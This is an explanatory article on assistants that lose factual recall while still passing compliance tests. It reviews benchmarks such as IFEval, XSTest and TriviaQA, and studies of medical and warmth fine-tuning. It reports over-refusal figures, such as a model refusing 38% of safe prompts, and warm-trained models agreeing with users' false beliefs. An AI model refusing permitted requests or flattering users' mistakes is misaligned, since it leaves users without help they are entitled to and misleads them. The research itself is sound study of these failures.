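# Loss of factual recall in AI assistants that still pass compliance tests

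## What compliance checks and fact-recall tests measure

An AI assistant is a language model trained to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Developers use compliance tests to check the last two behaviors. These tests don't measure whether the assistant's answers are factually correct, so its accuracy can fall while its compliance scores stay the same.

Suppose a user asks an assistant for Queen Elizabeth II's date of birth in one sentence with no capital letters. The assistant replies, "queen elizabeth ii's date of birth is 12 june 1931." The reply follows both formatting instructions but gives the wrong date (she was born on 21 April 1926). A program that checks the format looks for capitals, counts the sentences and passes the reply.

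### Instruction-following tests

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a test of 541 prompts, each with one or more instructions that a short program can verify. The 25 types of instruction include writing in all lower case, writing a set number of sentences, using a required keyword, avoiding commas and ending with a fixed phrase.

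IFEval produces two scores. A reply earns prompt-level credit only if it follows every instruction in the prompt, while the instruction-level score counts each instruction separately. If the assistant had given its date in two lower-case sentences, it would have failed the prompt but earned credit for one of the two instructions.

Each score also has a strict and a loose form. The strict form checks the reply as written. The loose form also checks seven altered copies, which leave out the asterisks that mark bold text, the first line, the last line, or some combination of these, and it counts a success if any version passes. This allows for a stray opening such as "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass a reply that broke its word limit. The choice of score matters when comparing studies, since GPT-4's replies in November 2023 scored 76.9% at the strict prompt level and 85.4% at the loose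 instruction level.

Some IFEval prompts ask for facts. One asks who built the first artificial ice rink, but the program checks only the word limit. Another asks whether the government made up the moon landing, and a reply containing the false answer "My answer is yes." passes.

Newer tests have harder constraints but work in mostly the same way. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes IFBench, a 2025 test with 58 types of constraint, each also checked by a program. Developers who build their own assistants can use Strands Agents' *Instruction Following Evaluator*, which returns a yes or a no on whether a reply obeyed the prompt. Its documentation explicitly excludes factual accuracy from that judgement.

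### Refusal tests

A refusal test has to catch a model both when it answers what it should refuse and when it refuses what it should answer. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. It also contains 200 unsafe prompts made by slightly editing the safe ones, for example by replacing the Python process with a person. Annotators labelled every reply as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, which mixes the two.

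A bad model could score well on either half of the test alone. Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, fully refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts but also 38% of the safe ones when it ran with its original system prompt (the standing instructions an operator places ahead of every conversation). An early Mistral model without a system prompt fully refused under 1% of the safe prompts but only 23.5% of the unsafe ones.

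Labelling by hand is slow, and later users often automate it. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, took 100 prompts of each kind and counted a refusal whenever one of 27 stock phrases turned up in the first 300 characters of a reply. They then averaged the two sides:

balanced score = ½ × (share of unsafe prompts refused + share of safe prompts answered)

A model that refuses everything scores 0.5 on this measure, and so does a model that refuses nothing, so a score of 0.5 is no evidence that a model refuses selectively. Phrase matching also misclassifies some replies. When Röttger and colleagues tried it, it counted a reply beginning "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster" as a refusal.

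One of XSTest's safe prompts is the question about the queen's date of birth. Röttger and colleagues wanted to measure only needless refusal, so they accepted any direct attempt at an answer, "regardless of how accurate or relevant the answer is". A wrong date such as 12 June 1931 would therefore pass XSTest too.

### Open recall

Open recall, or closed-book question answering, means answering a factual question without documents, search or answer options. A fact-recall probe is a question asked this way that has a known answer. The difficulty is deciding whether a free-form reply matches that answer.

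Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, gathered about 95,000 question-and-answer pairs from trivia websites. They meant them as a reading test and supplied documents with each question. Later researchers, among them Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, left the documents out and used the questions to test recall. TriviaQA has two standard scores. Exact match gives a point if the reply is the accepted answer or one of its listed aliases, and nothing otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the reply's words that appear in the accepted answer, and R is the share of the accepted answer's words that appear in the reply, then

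F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Exact match and F1 don't suit chatty assistants very well. If the question is who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed* and the reference answer is "Jack Higgins", the correct reply "It was Jack Higgins" scores zero on exact match and 2/3 on F1 (precision ½, recall 1). The wrong answer "Jack London" gets an F1 of ½. An assistant that merely becomes wordier will therefore appear to have forgotten facts.

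A more lenient rule is to search the reply for the answer. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions generated from a public database of facts, and marked a reply as correct if any part of it matched an accepted answer. This rule accepts answers in full sentences, but it also accepts a reply that lists several candidates if one is right. PopQA is mainly useful for grading facts by how well known their subject is, measured by Wikipedia page views. A version of GPT-3 correctly answered 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects, compared with about 35% for GPT-3 on the whole set. Scores had the least room to fall on these rare facts, which seldom appear in training text and which few models know.

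The search rule and the IFEval checks are both simple programs, so a researcher can run them on the same reply. Mittal (2026) did this in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, adding TriviaQA questions to IFEval prompts and scoring instruction compliance and factual accuracy separately.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short questions with one undisputed answer each. About a third of the answers are dates. A language model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last label matters in any study of lost facts, because an assistant that starts replying "I don't know" gives fewer correct answers without giving more false ones.

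SimpleQA's headline figure, the F-score, is a harmonic mean, like F1. It combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o got 38.2% right and left 1% unanswered, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and left 35% unanswered. Their F-scores were 38.4 and 35.0, much closer than their shares of correct answers. Wei and colleagues note that the F-score can still reward guessing, and suggest a stricter scheme in which a wrong answer loses p points. If p is 9, a model has to be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero.

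Model graders also make mistakes. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 cleaner questions and had the original grader mark each reply ten times. The grader's marks varied most on replies such as 180 stars an hour when the reference answer was 200, or a polite explanation that the information is hard to find. They also consider TriviaQA too easy to separate the best models, which is less of a problem when comparing a model with its own earlier version.

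### Multiple choice and perplexity

Many studies that report on "knowledge" test only recognition, where the model chooses or ranks the right answer from given options, and not open recall. The usual test is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-option questions on school, university and professional subjects.

A multiple-choice score need not involve a written answer. Dhoka and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the four answer letters and took the highest as its choice. Mittal let the model write a reply and extracted the letter from it. Some other tests compare the probability of each option's full text. In every version, blind guessing earns about 25% on four options, so low scores need care: one small unpruned model in the study by Dhoka and colleagues scored 32%, only seven points above chance. To allow for this they report a chance-corrected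 share of the original score,

(score after − chance) / (score before − chance)

A model may fail to produce the queen's date of birth and still choose it from a list. If other tests show that the model holds a fact it cannot produce, this is an access failure. If no test that anyone has tried can recover the fact, researchers call this erasure. A single failed test is not enough to distinguish the two.

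Perplexity involves no questions at all. It measures how badly a model predicts running text, and lower is better. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Because perplexity averages over all the text, a single fact hardly changes it. If one token in a thousand carries the year of the queen's birth, and damage to the model cuts that token's probability from 0.5 to 0.01, perplexity rises by about 0.4%. Jin and colleagues similarly argue that aggregate measures in general miss subtle but important effects of shrinking a model.

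### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

A language model can draw a fact from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, or from text in its prompt, such as a user's document or web search results. Jin and colleagues used three kinds of question to separate these sources. In the first, the model gets only the question and has to rely on its weights. In the second, it also gets a passage containing the answer and might use either source. In the third, the passage contradicts what the model learned in training, and the correct answer is the one in the passage, so if the passage gives 1931 as the queen's birth year, the model should answer 1931.

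An assistant's scores can differ widely depending on whether it answers from its weights or from search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 mini, by now an old model, scored 16.0% on questions it had to answer from its weights and 67.9% on questions it could use a search tool to answer. The gap exaggerates the difference between the two sources because the two sets of questions differ. GPT-5 mini also declined to answer 67.6% of the weights-only questions and got about half of the rest right. Still, an assistant with search on can lose many facts from its weights before its users notice, so a fact-recall probe has to run with search off.

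### Silent loss

Silent loss is a fall in open recall while scores on the compliance tests in use stay within their normal range. The table compares it with the other possible outcomes, using invented scores for one assistant. Before a change to the model, the assistant scores 84 on IFEval, 93 on XSTest (the balanced score, out of 100) and 60 on a set of 1,000 fact-recall probes. Each cell gives scores the assistant might have after the change.

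| | Open recall holds | Open recall falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Compliance holds** | IFEval 83, XSTest 93, recall 59: no loss found | IFEval 84, XSTest 92, recall 45: silent loss |
| **Compliance falls** | IFEval 61, XSTest 91, recall 60: facts intact, instructions missed | IFEval 58, XSTest 78, recall 41: general damage, visible in the compliance tests |

The normal range is the spread of scores expected from an unchanged assistant. With 541 prompts and a score near 84, sampling error alone can shift the score by about three points either way, so a drop from 84 to 83 is not evidence of a change. A fifteen-point drop in recall on 1,000 questions is far larger than sampling error would explain.

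Several kinds of change can reduce factual recall. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical questions or warm-sounding replies. Pruning removes weights, neurons or whole layers from a trained model so that it needs less memory or computation to run. Quantisation stores or computes the model's numbers with fewer bits. Going from sixteen bits to four reduces the possible values of each number from 65,536 to 16. Editing alters selected weights so that the model gives a new answer, true or false, to a particular question. A service's operator can also swap the model, rewrite the system prompt or switch off search, sometimes without telling users.

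Placing a real model in the table requires an instruction-following test, a refusal test and an open-recall test, each run before and after the change. Few researchers have run all three. Dhoka and colleagues ran IFEval, XSTest and MMLU on pruned models, but no open-recall test. Jin and colleagues measured open recall on pruned models but ran neither compliance test. Mittal scored form and fact together, but on unaltered models and without a refusal test. The cases differ in which tests the researchers ran, and each should be judged accordingly. A study with no refusal test, for example, can at most show that recall fell while instruction-following held.

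## A model fine-tuned on medical questions

Developers often make a medical assistant by fine-tuning a general model on medical examples. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects a model's recall of facts outside medicine. They fine-tuned three models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, using the correct option and an explanation as the target reply. All three models then scored higher on medical questions and lower on trivia.

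The largest was Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. The other two were the 7-billion and 3-billion versions of Qwen2.5, from Alibaba. The table gives each score in percent, before and after fine-tuning.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (multiple choice) | 58.14 → 59.43 | 56.18 → 61.27 | 51.54 → 55.75 |
| MMLU, medical subjects (multiple choice) | 71.54 → 72.20 | 76.45 → 76.04 | 68.87 → 67.97 |
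| MMLU, other subjects (multiple choice) | 64.82 → 65.51 | 73.26 → 73.75 | 66.74 → 67.45 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 44.17 → 42.65 | 64.75 → 49.03 | 58.74 → 45.89 |
| TriviaQA, exact match (open recall) | 65.03 → 43.95 | 32.96 → 23.27 | 30.57 → 1.04 |
| TriviaQA, F1 (open recall) | 71.04 → 56.59 | 43.06 → 31.41 | 39.10 → 13.58 |
| PopQA, exact match (open recall) | 19.30 → 11.60 | 5.51 → 4.95 | 2.97 → 1.45 |

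The Llama model lost 21 points on TriviaQA and nearly 8 on PopQA, while both of its MMLU scores rose slightly. The 3B Qwen model lost almost all its exact matches on TriviaQA, yet its MMLU scores moved by less than a point. But both Qwen models lost more than 12 points on another recognition test, TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The version used here scores the share of probability that a model places on the true options.

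Chen and colleagues ran no instruction-following or refusal tests, so their study cannot show silent loss. Such tests would have meant little for the Llama model, because the team started from the base version, which Meta had not trained to follow instructions. In the Qwen models, compliance may have fallen along with recall. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues fine-tuned six other models on about 534,000 medical examples, and four of the six lost between 17.6 and 31.4 points on IFEval, an instruction-following test.

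Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) combined the necessary tests in *CapTrack*. They ran PopQA, IFEval and a set of harmful requests called HarmBench, among other tests, on models fine-tuned on medical or legal data. One 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.7% on IFEval after legal training but lost 16.4% on multilingual tests. But their summary scores average PopQA with tests of maths, coding and multiple-choice knowledge, which can hide a fall in recall.

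### The same facts in two formats

Chen and colleagues asked a set of TriviaQA questions in both open and multiple-choice form, with the same correct answer among the options. This tested whether the model could recognize facts it failed to produce, which comparing TriviaQA and MMLU scores can't show because the two benchmarks differ in content as well as format. Exact match on the open questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, but multiple-choice accuracy on the same facts barely changed.

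They also checked how highly the model ranked the correct answer when it had no options to choose from. To do this they fed it the question followed by the correct answer and recorded the probability of each token. The answer's first token came top of the model's ranking almost as often as before fine-tuning. (Pruning can push a correct answer down this ranking, as a later section describes.)

If the right first token is still the most probable one, the model should usually start its reply correctly, and the mismatch must arise later. This fits one of the paper's examples, in which the fine-tuned model begins with the right word and then runs on into an explanation much like those in its medical training data.

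### Wordy answers counted as lost facts

To see how common such cases were, Chen and colleagues examined 300 TriviaQA questions that the original model had answered correctly and the fine-tuned model had failed, as scored by exact match. They sorted the failed replies into four groups: wrong format or too many words, a wrong name, a valid answer that exact match rejected, and no answer. The first group made up 77.3% of the failures. Labels from a second language model, used as a judge, matched 97.3% of theirs.

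They then put four worked examples before each question to show the model the expected form of answer. This recovered 270 of the 300 answers (90%). Format and wordiness account for only 232 cases, so at least 38 of the recovered answers came from the other groups. Any of these where the model had first given a wrong name were access failures, since the model still held the right answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, similarly distinguish facts that a model never stored from stored facts that it fails to recall. They add a middle group of facts that the model recalls only after extra reasoning.

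Applying these percentages to the Llama model's 21-point fall on TriviaQA gives a rough estimate of how much knowledge it lost. The form of the reply accounts for about 16 points, which leaves at most 5 for wrong names and missing answers. Only about 2 points stayed lost when the prompt included examples, and even those don't prove that the knowledge was erased. The 5-point and 2-point figures could be somewhat higher, because 21 points is the net fall. If the fine-tuned model correctly answered some questions that the original model missed, it lost more than 21 points on the questions the original got right.

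The estimate may not apply to the Qwen models. F1 gives partial credit to wordy answers, so it should fall less than exact match when wordiness is the problem. The gap between the two scores grew from 6.0 to 12.6 points on the Llama model and from 8.5 to 12.5 on the 3B Qwen model. On the 7B Qwen model it shrank from 10.1 to 8.1, which gives no sign that wordiness caused the fall.

Chen and colleagues scored PopQA by exact match too. Most of the wordy replies would probably have passed under PopQA's original rule, which counts a reply as correct if it contains the answer.

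Prompt format also exaggerated the damage in *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026), an experiment with question-and-answer data made from speech. Fine-tuning appeared to lower scores by 3.1 points when every model received the same prompt format, but by only 1.6 points when each received the format that suited it best. The format therefore accounted for about half the apparent loss. The remaining loss was small but larger than the typical difference between repeated training runs, 0.46 points.

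An older study helps explain why form changes so easily. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, trained three models on biomedical abstracts. They had ChatGPT rewrite passages so that only the topic, the style or the facts changed, and compared the probabilities the models gave to each version. Most of the change during training was in topic and style, which shifted after only a few thousand abstracts and most strongly in the first ten tokens. Factual knowledge changed more slowly and much less, though the changes kept growing with more training.

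### Matching the original model's predictions

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called Recall-Anchored Distillation (RAD). Its aim is to let the model learn medicine while keeping its predictions on other text close to those of the original. It relies on a common way of fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. With the additions switched off, the original model is still there to compare against. Training then goes as follows:

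1. The model trains on a batch of medical questions in the usual way.
2. It also reads a passage from a set of 10,000 Wikipedia-style texts, each split into an opening and a continuation. Chen and colleagues removed any text containing a question or answer from TriviaQA or PopQA, so the model could not simply relearn the test answers.
3. At each token of the continuation, the original model (additions off) and the fine-tuned model (additions on) each give a probability to every possible next token.
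4. A penalty measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and training adjusts the added weights to reduce it.

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(w) is the fine-tuned model's probability for token w and q(w) is the original's, then

d = Σ p(w) × ln( p(w) / q(w) )

summed over all tokens. It is zero when the two models agree. If only two tokens were possible, and the original gave them 0.9 and 0.1 while the fine-tuned model gave each 0.5, d would be about 0.51. RAD caps d at 5 for any one token, so that a few large disagreements don't dominate, and averages it over the continuation. The total that training minimizes is

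total loss = medical loss + 1.5 × average penalty

On the Llama model, RAD raised TriviaQA exact match from 43.95 to 51.62, recovering 36% of the loss from ordinary fine-tuning, and PopQA from 11.60 to 15.20, recovering nearly half of the loss. The 3B Qwen model went from 1.04 to 9.04 on TriviaQA, still far below its original 30.57. The 7B model gained almost nothing on TriviaQA (23.27 to 23.68), though its TruthfulQA score recovered from 49.03 to 58.14. Medical scores stayed within a point of those from ordinary fine-tuning.

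Some of the gain probably comes from changes in the form of the answers. The Llama model's exact match rose by 7.7 points but its F1 by only 5.6, as expected if some replies had merely become shorter. For anyone who controls the prompt, adding four examples is also much cheaper than retraining.

A simpler approach is replay, which mixes general text into the training data and trains the model to predict it in the usual way. Chen and colleagues tried this with the same Wikipedia-style passages, and the Llama model did worse than with no remedy. Its TriviaQA score fell to 32.87 and its PopQA score to 3.40. Replay treats the token that came next in the passage as the only right answer, so it trains the model on a new text. RAD instead preserves the original model's preferences among all the tokens that might have followed.

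Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found the same contrast when they trained a small Llama assistant to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Plain replay of text from another model's training data made forgetting worse, while a KL penalty on the same text almost eliminated it. They measured forgetting only with multiple-choice questions, so their result is weak evidence about open recall.

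Replay can work when the text resembles the model's pre-training data, the general text it first learned from. In another experiment by Marek and colleagues, plain replay of a model's own pre-training text did nearly as well as the KL penalty. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) likewise reports that replay reduced forgetting, measured by how well models predicted the kind of web text they had first trained on. Developers who fine-tune someone else's model often can't get its training data. As an alternative, Marek and colleagues have the model generate the replay text itself.

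### New facts that disturb old ones

Wordiness doesn't explain the wrong names among the 300 answers. One possible cause is that medical training data contains facts the model did not already hold. Chen and colleagues did not test this, but other researchers have studied how learning new facts affects a model's recall of old ones.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first tested which facts a Google model, PaLM 2-S, could already recall. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, sampled many answers, and counted a fact as unknown if none was correct. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on question sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions. Training and test questions had the same format, so a format mismatch is unlikely to explain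 any fall in accuracy.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Unknown facts did little harm if training stopped after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned few of them. The harm came with longer training. In a model trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on the facts that it had originally answered most reliably was 95.6% at the early stop and 55.8% after 50 passes. Across all the training sets, a simple formula fitted the results well:

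accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the whole training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same for unknown examples. In a set that is half known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned both halves should score about 36.4%.

Gekhman and colleagues suggested stopping fine-tuning early or leaving out facts the model doesn't know. They also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model attempted then stayed at 61.8% however long the model trained, but it left more than 40% of questions unanswered.

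Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 and Llama models. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it knew. Accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. Without the new facts in the training data, it ended at about 96%. With the new facts included, accuracy fell further, from about 64% to 43%, on facts the model had originally recalled with only some prompts.

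Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the fall:

- **Capacity.** The model has limited room, so new facts push out old ones. The damage should grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about.
- **Imitation of answers.** Every training example rewards giving an answer, even when the model doesn't hold the fact, so it learns to guess. Any kind of unknown fact should do similar damage.
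- **Interference.** New facts alter the internal representations of similar names. The damage should depend on how closely the new names resemble old ones.

To separate them, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. After it learned a million facts with realistic names, its accuracy on real places was 39 points below its peak. With random codes, accuracy never fell more than about 4 points, even after a million facts.

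Replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with random ones produced names of intermediate realism. With 10,000 facts, the drops were 2.1 points for random codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for the intermediate names, and 10.3 for fully realistic names. The drop was larger for the kinds of names whose representations in the original model were more similar to those of real cities.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which learning a new fact changes the score of each possible answer to an old question by

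change in score = η × A × (k_new · k_old)

Here η is the learning rate and A depends on the answers involved. The last term measures the overlap between the model's representations of the new and old names. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also makes "Greece" a stronger answer for Milan, while learning the same about a random code has little effect on the model's answer for Milan.

The results are strong evidence for interference, but don't entirely rule out imitation. Random codes look nothing like real place names, so a habit of guessing learned on them might not carry over to questions about real places. However, representations of real places shifted about twice as far when the model learned realistic names, as expected from interference but not from guessing alone. Capacity can still matter in other models. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model, with 6 million weights,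 on so much text that it had little spare capacity, and it could not learn Spanish well without getting worse at English.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, saw signs of interference in a model's wrong answers. They taught a Qwen3 model 20 invented facts one at a time, each by repeating a single statement. In 54 cases the finished model failed every question about an earlier fact, and 69% of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later. Yet the statement of the forgotten fact typically kept about 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned it. Many of these cases may therefore be access failures, although O'Neill and colleagues didn't show that the answers could be recovered.

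Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation, which resembles RAD, for developers who want a model to learn new facts. They first train the model for one pass on facts it already knows, so it learns the question format, and save a copy. They then train it on the full data with a KL penalty for departing from the copy's predictions. Unlike RAD, this needs no extra text. Accuracy on old facts fell by 2 points instead of 15, and the model still learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% in ordinary training. Penalizing changes to the weights worked much less well.

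Another precaution is to include important facts in the fine-tuning data. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model could recall 43 identifiers from a catalog of gene functions before fine-tuning. Its recall was 90% less likely to degrade for those included in the fine-tuning data than for those left out.

Kaplan and colleagues also came close to testing for silent loss. They fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, then measured its recall of facts it had known and its score on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares its replies with reference replies. They did not run IFEval or a refusal test. The AlpacaEval score rose from 38.8% to 50.5%, while recall climbed from 82.1% to 86.9% during training and then fell to 79.5%. The recall test had only 229 questions, so the net fall of 2.6 points amounts to six questions,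 too few to establish a loss. The fall from the peak was 17 questions. With self-distillation, recall ended at 85.2% and the AlpacaEval score reached 52.3%.

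## Assistants trained to sound warmer

Training an assistant to sound warmer, unlike medical fine-tuning, is meant to change only its tone, but it can also make its answers less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested this on five assistants. The warm versions gave more wrong answers but refused harmful requests about as often as before, which is close to a loss of factual recall that compliance tests miss. A revised version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), appeared in *Nature* with an extra control and a more cautious title.

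### Making and testing the warm models

The five assistants were GPT-4o, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5-32B and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, all from 2024. Unlike the base Llama model in the medical study, all five had already been trained by their makers to follow instructions.

Ibrahim and colleagues took their training data from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. They selected 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies, spread evenly over six kinds of request, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the voice of a close, supportive friend. They told GPT-4o to keep every factual detail and to validate the user's feelings. They then compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals. Even if all 50 matched, up to 6% of the rest could contain an error introduced by the rewriting.

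Each model trained on the warm replies for two passes, then answered four sets of open-ended questions: 500 from TriviaQA, 500 from TruthfulQA, 500 medical exam questions from MedQA reworded as if a user were asking about a relative, and 125 from Disinfo, which covers conspiracy theories and other disinformation.

GPT-4o graded the replies and accepted any that contained the right answer somewhere, so wordiness, which caused most of the apparent loss in the medical Llama model, didn't lower scores here. Warm replies were shorter on average (734 characters against 877), and adjusting for length barely changed the results. The team left out replies in which a model declined to answer, except on Disinfo, where declining counted as correct. On TriviaQA no model declined more than about 1% of the time, so leaving out those replies can't explain much of the result there.

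### Neutral, sad and mistaken users

On unmodified questions, the average error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. TriviaQA tests open recall most directly. MedQA also requires medical reasoning, while TruthfulQA and Disinfo test whether a model repeats popular falsehoods.

Ibrahim and colleagues then asked the same questions with an extra sentence about the user's mood, relationship with the assistant or reasons for asking. In some versions the user also stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" when asking for the capital of France. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after warm training, with the four question sets combined.

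| Model | Neutral | User is sad | User states a false belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 70.7 → 70.5 | 71.1 → 58.1 | 66.7 → 61.5 | 66.4 → 51.4 |
| Mistral Small | 83.0 → 67.9 | 81.7 → 72.5 | 75.6 → 62.3 | 74.5 → 60.6 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 → 73.0 | 81.6 → 60.8 | 78.9 → 65.7 | 76.8 → 49.3 |
| Llama-70B | 78.5 → 73.7 | 78.6 → 67.1 | 71.8 → 67.3 | 71.9 → 61.7 |
| GPT-4o | 91.9 → 87.8 | 90.7 → 88.4 | 89.5 → 82.7 | 89.2 → 82.3 |

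Both versions of the paper give their main result as a rise in errors of 10 to 30 points. On neutral questions, only Mistral Small's errors rose that much. The average rise on those questions was 6.8 points, or 7.4 in a regression that adjusts for differences between models and tasks, and Llama-8B's errors barely rose. The largest rise in the table was 27.5 points, for Qwen when the user was both sad and mistaken.

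Users' sadness widened the average accuracy gap between warm and original models to 11.9 points in the regression. Anger and happiness made no clear difference, and admiration for the assistant narrowed the gap to 5.2 points. But the effect of sadness came from only three models. Mistral Small and GPT-4o lost less accuracy with sad users than with neutral ones.

### Refusals and general ability

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran MMLU, GSM8K and AdvBench before and after warm training. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests, scored by the percentage refused. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

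| Model | AdvBench, harmful requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 97.9 (96.7–99.0) → 98.3 (97.1–99.2) | 63.8 → 55.2 | 77.1 → 75.2 |
| Mistral Small | 51.5 (47.3–56.2) → 52.1 (47.7–56.4) | 70.5 → 70.5 | 84.9 → 82.2 |
| Qwen-32B | 99.0 (98.1–99.8) → 98.7 (97.5–99.4) | 81.7 → 82.9 | 86.3 → 86.4 |
| Llama-70B | 95.4 (93.6–97.1) → 93.5 (91.3–95.6) | 83.4 → 83.3 | 89.3 → 88.9 |
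| GPT-4o | 98.7 (97.7–99.6) → 98.5 (97.3–99.4) | 84.3 → 82.2 | 85.9 → 86.7 |

Refusal rates on AdvBench changed by no more than two points, and the intervals overlap for every model. A developer who checked only AdvBench would have seen little change while answers to ordinary questions got worse. These results are consistent with silent loss, but the study included no instruction-following test, so the warm models may also have become worse at following length limits or formats. AdvBench also has no harmless prompts like those in XSTest, so it can't detect needless refusals.

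The warmer models may have kept refusing harmful requests partly because of their training data. About a sixth of the conversations came from a refusal category, which Ibrahim and colleagues included so that the models would not learn to stop refusing. When Cheung and Yang (2026) repeated the warm rewriting on four smaller models in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, refusal of harmful requests weakened in two and improved in two.

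Llama-8B reversed the expected pattern, losing 8.6 points on MMLU but only 0.2 on neutral open questions. Its MMLU loss may come from answer formatting, since a program had to find the chosen letter in a written reply. Cheung and Yang avoided multiple-choice safety tests because, they note, warm training makes models worse at keeping to the answer format.

### Cold replies and unaltered replies

To check whether any further training on these conversations would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the warm replies to be direct and neutral, then trained Qwen-32B and Llama-70B on them. On neutral questions, Qwen lost 1.2 points, compared with 9.7 after warm training, and Llama-70B gained 7.1. The *Nature* version adds a cold GPT-4o, which stayed close to the original model, although they trained it at a lower learning rate than the warm one.

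In Qwen and Llama-70B, neither the choice of conversations nor the amount of training was enough to cause the loss. Factual errors introduced in the warm rewriting are also an unlikely cause, because the cold replies were made from the warm ones and would have contained most of the same errors. But the team did not train cold versions of Mistral Small, which had the largest neutral loss, or Llama-8B.

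Cold replies are also more concise than warm ones. Concision may suit factual questions, so cold training could offset some of the harm that fine-tuning would otherwise do. A cleaner comparison would use the original ChatGPT replies. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with three small models and 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, about ten times as many as Ibrahim and colleagues used. The table shows the percentage of 500 TriviaQA questions answered with an exact match and the percentage of replies to 700 safety prompts that a GPT-4o judge rated safe.

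| Model | TriviaQA: before / original replies / warm replies | Safe replies: before / original replies / warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 / 64 / 60 | 81 / 84 / 79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54 / 49 / 45 | 93 / 87 / 89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 49 / 35 / 44 | 90 / 89 / 86 |

Training on the original replies lowered TriviaQA scores by an average of 7 points, and training on warm ones lowered them by 6.7. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is the mismatch between long chats and short test questions, not warmth. However, their TriviaQA results don't rule out an effect of warmth. In Llama and Qwen3, scores fell 4 points more with warm replies than with the originals. That difference is 20 questions out of 500, and it could be due to chance or to exact-match scoring, which penalizes friendly preambles.

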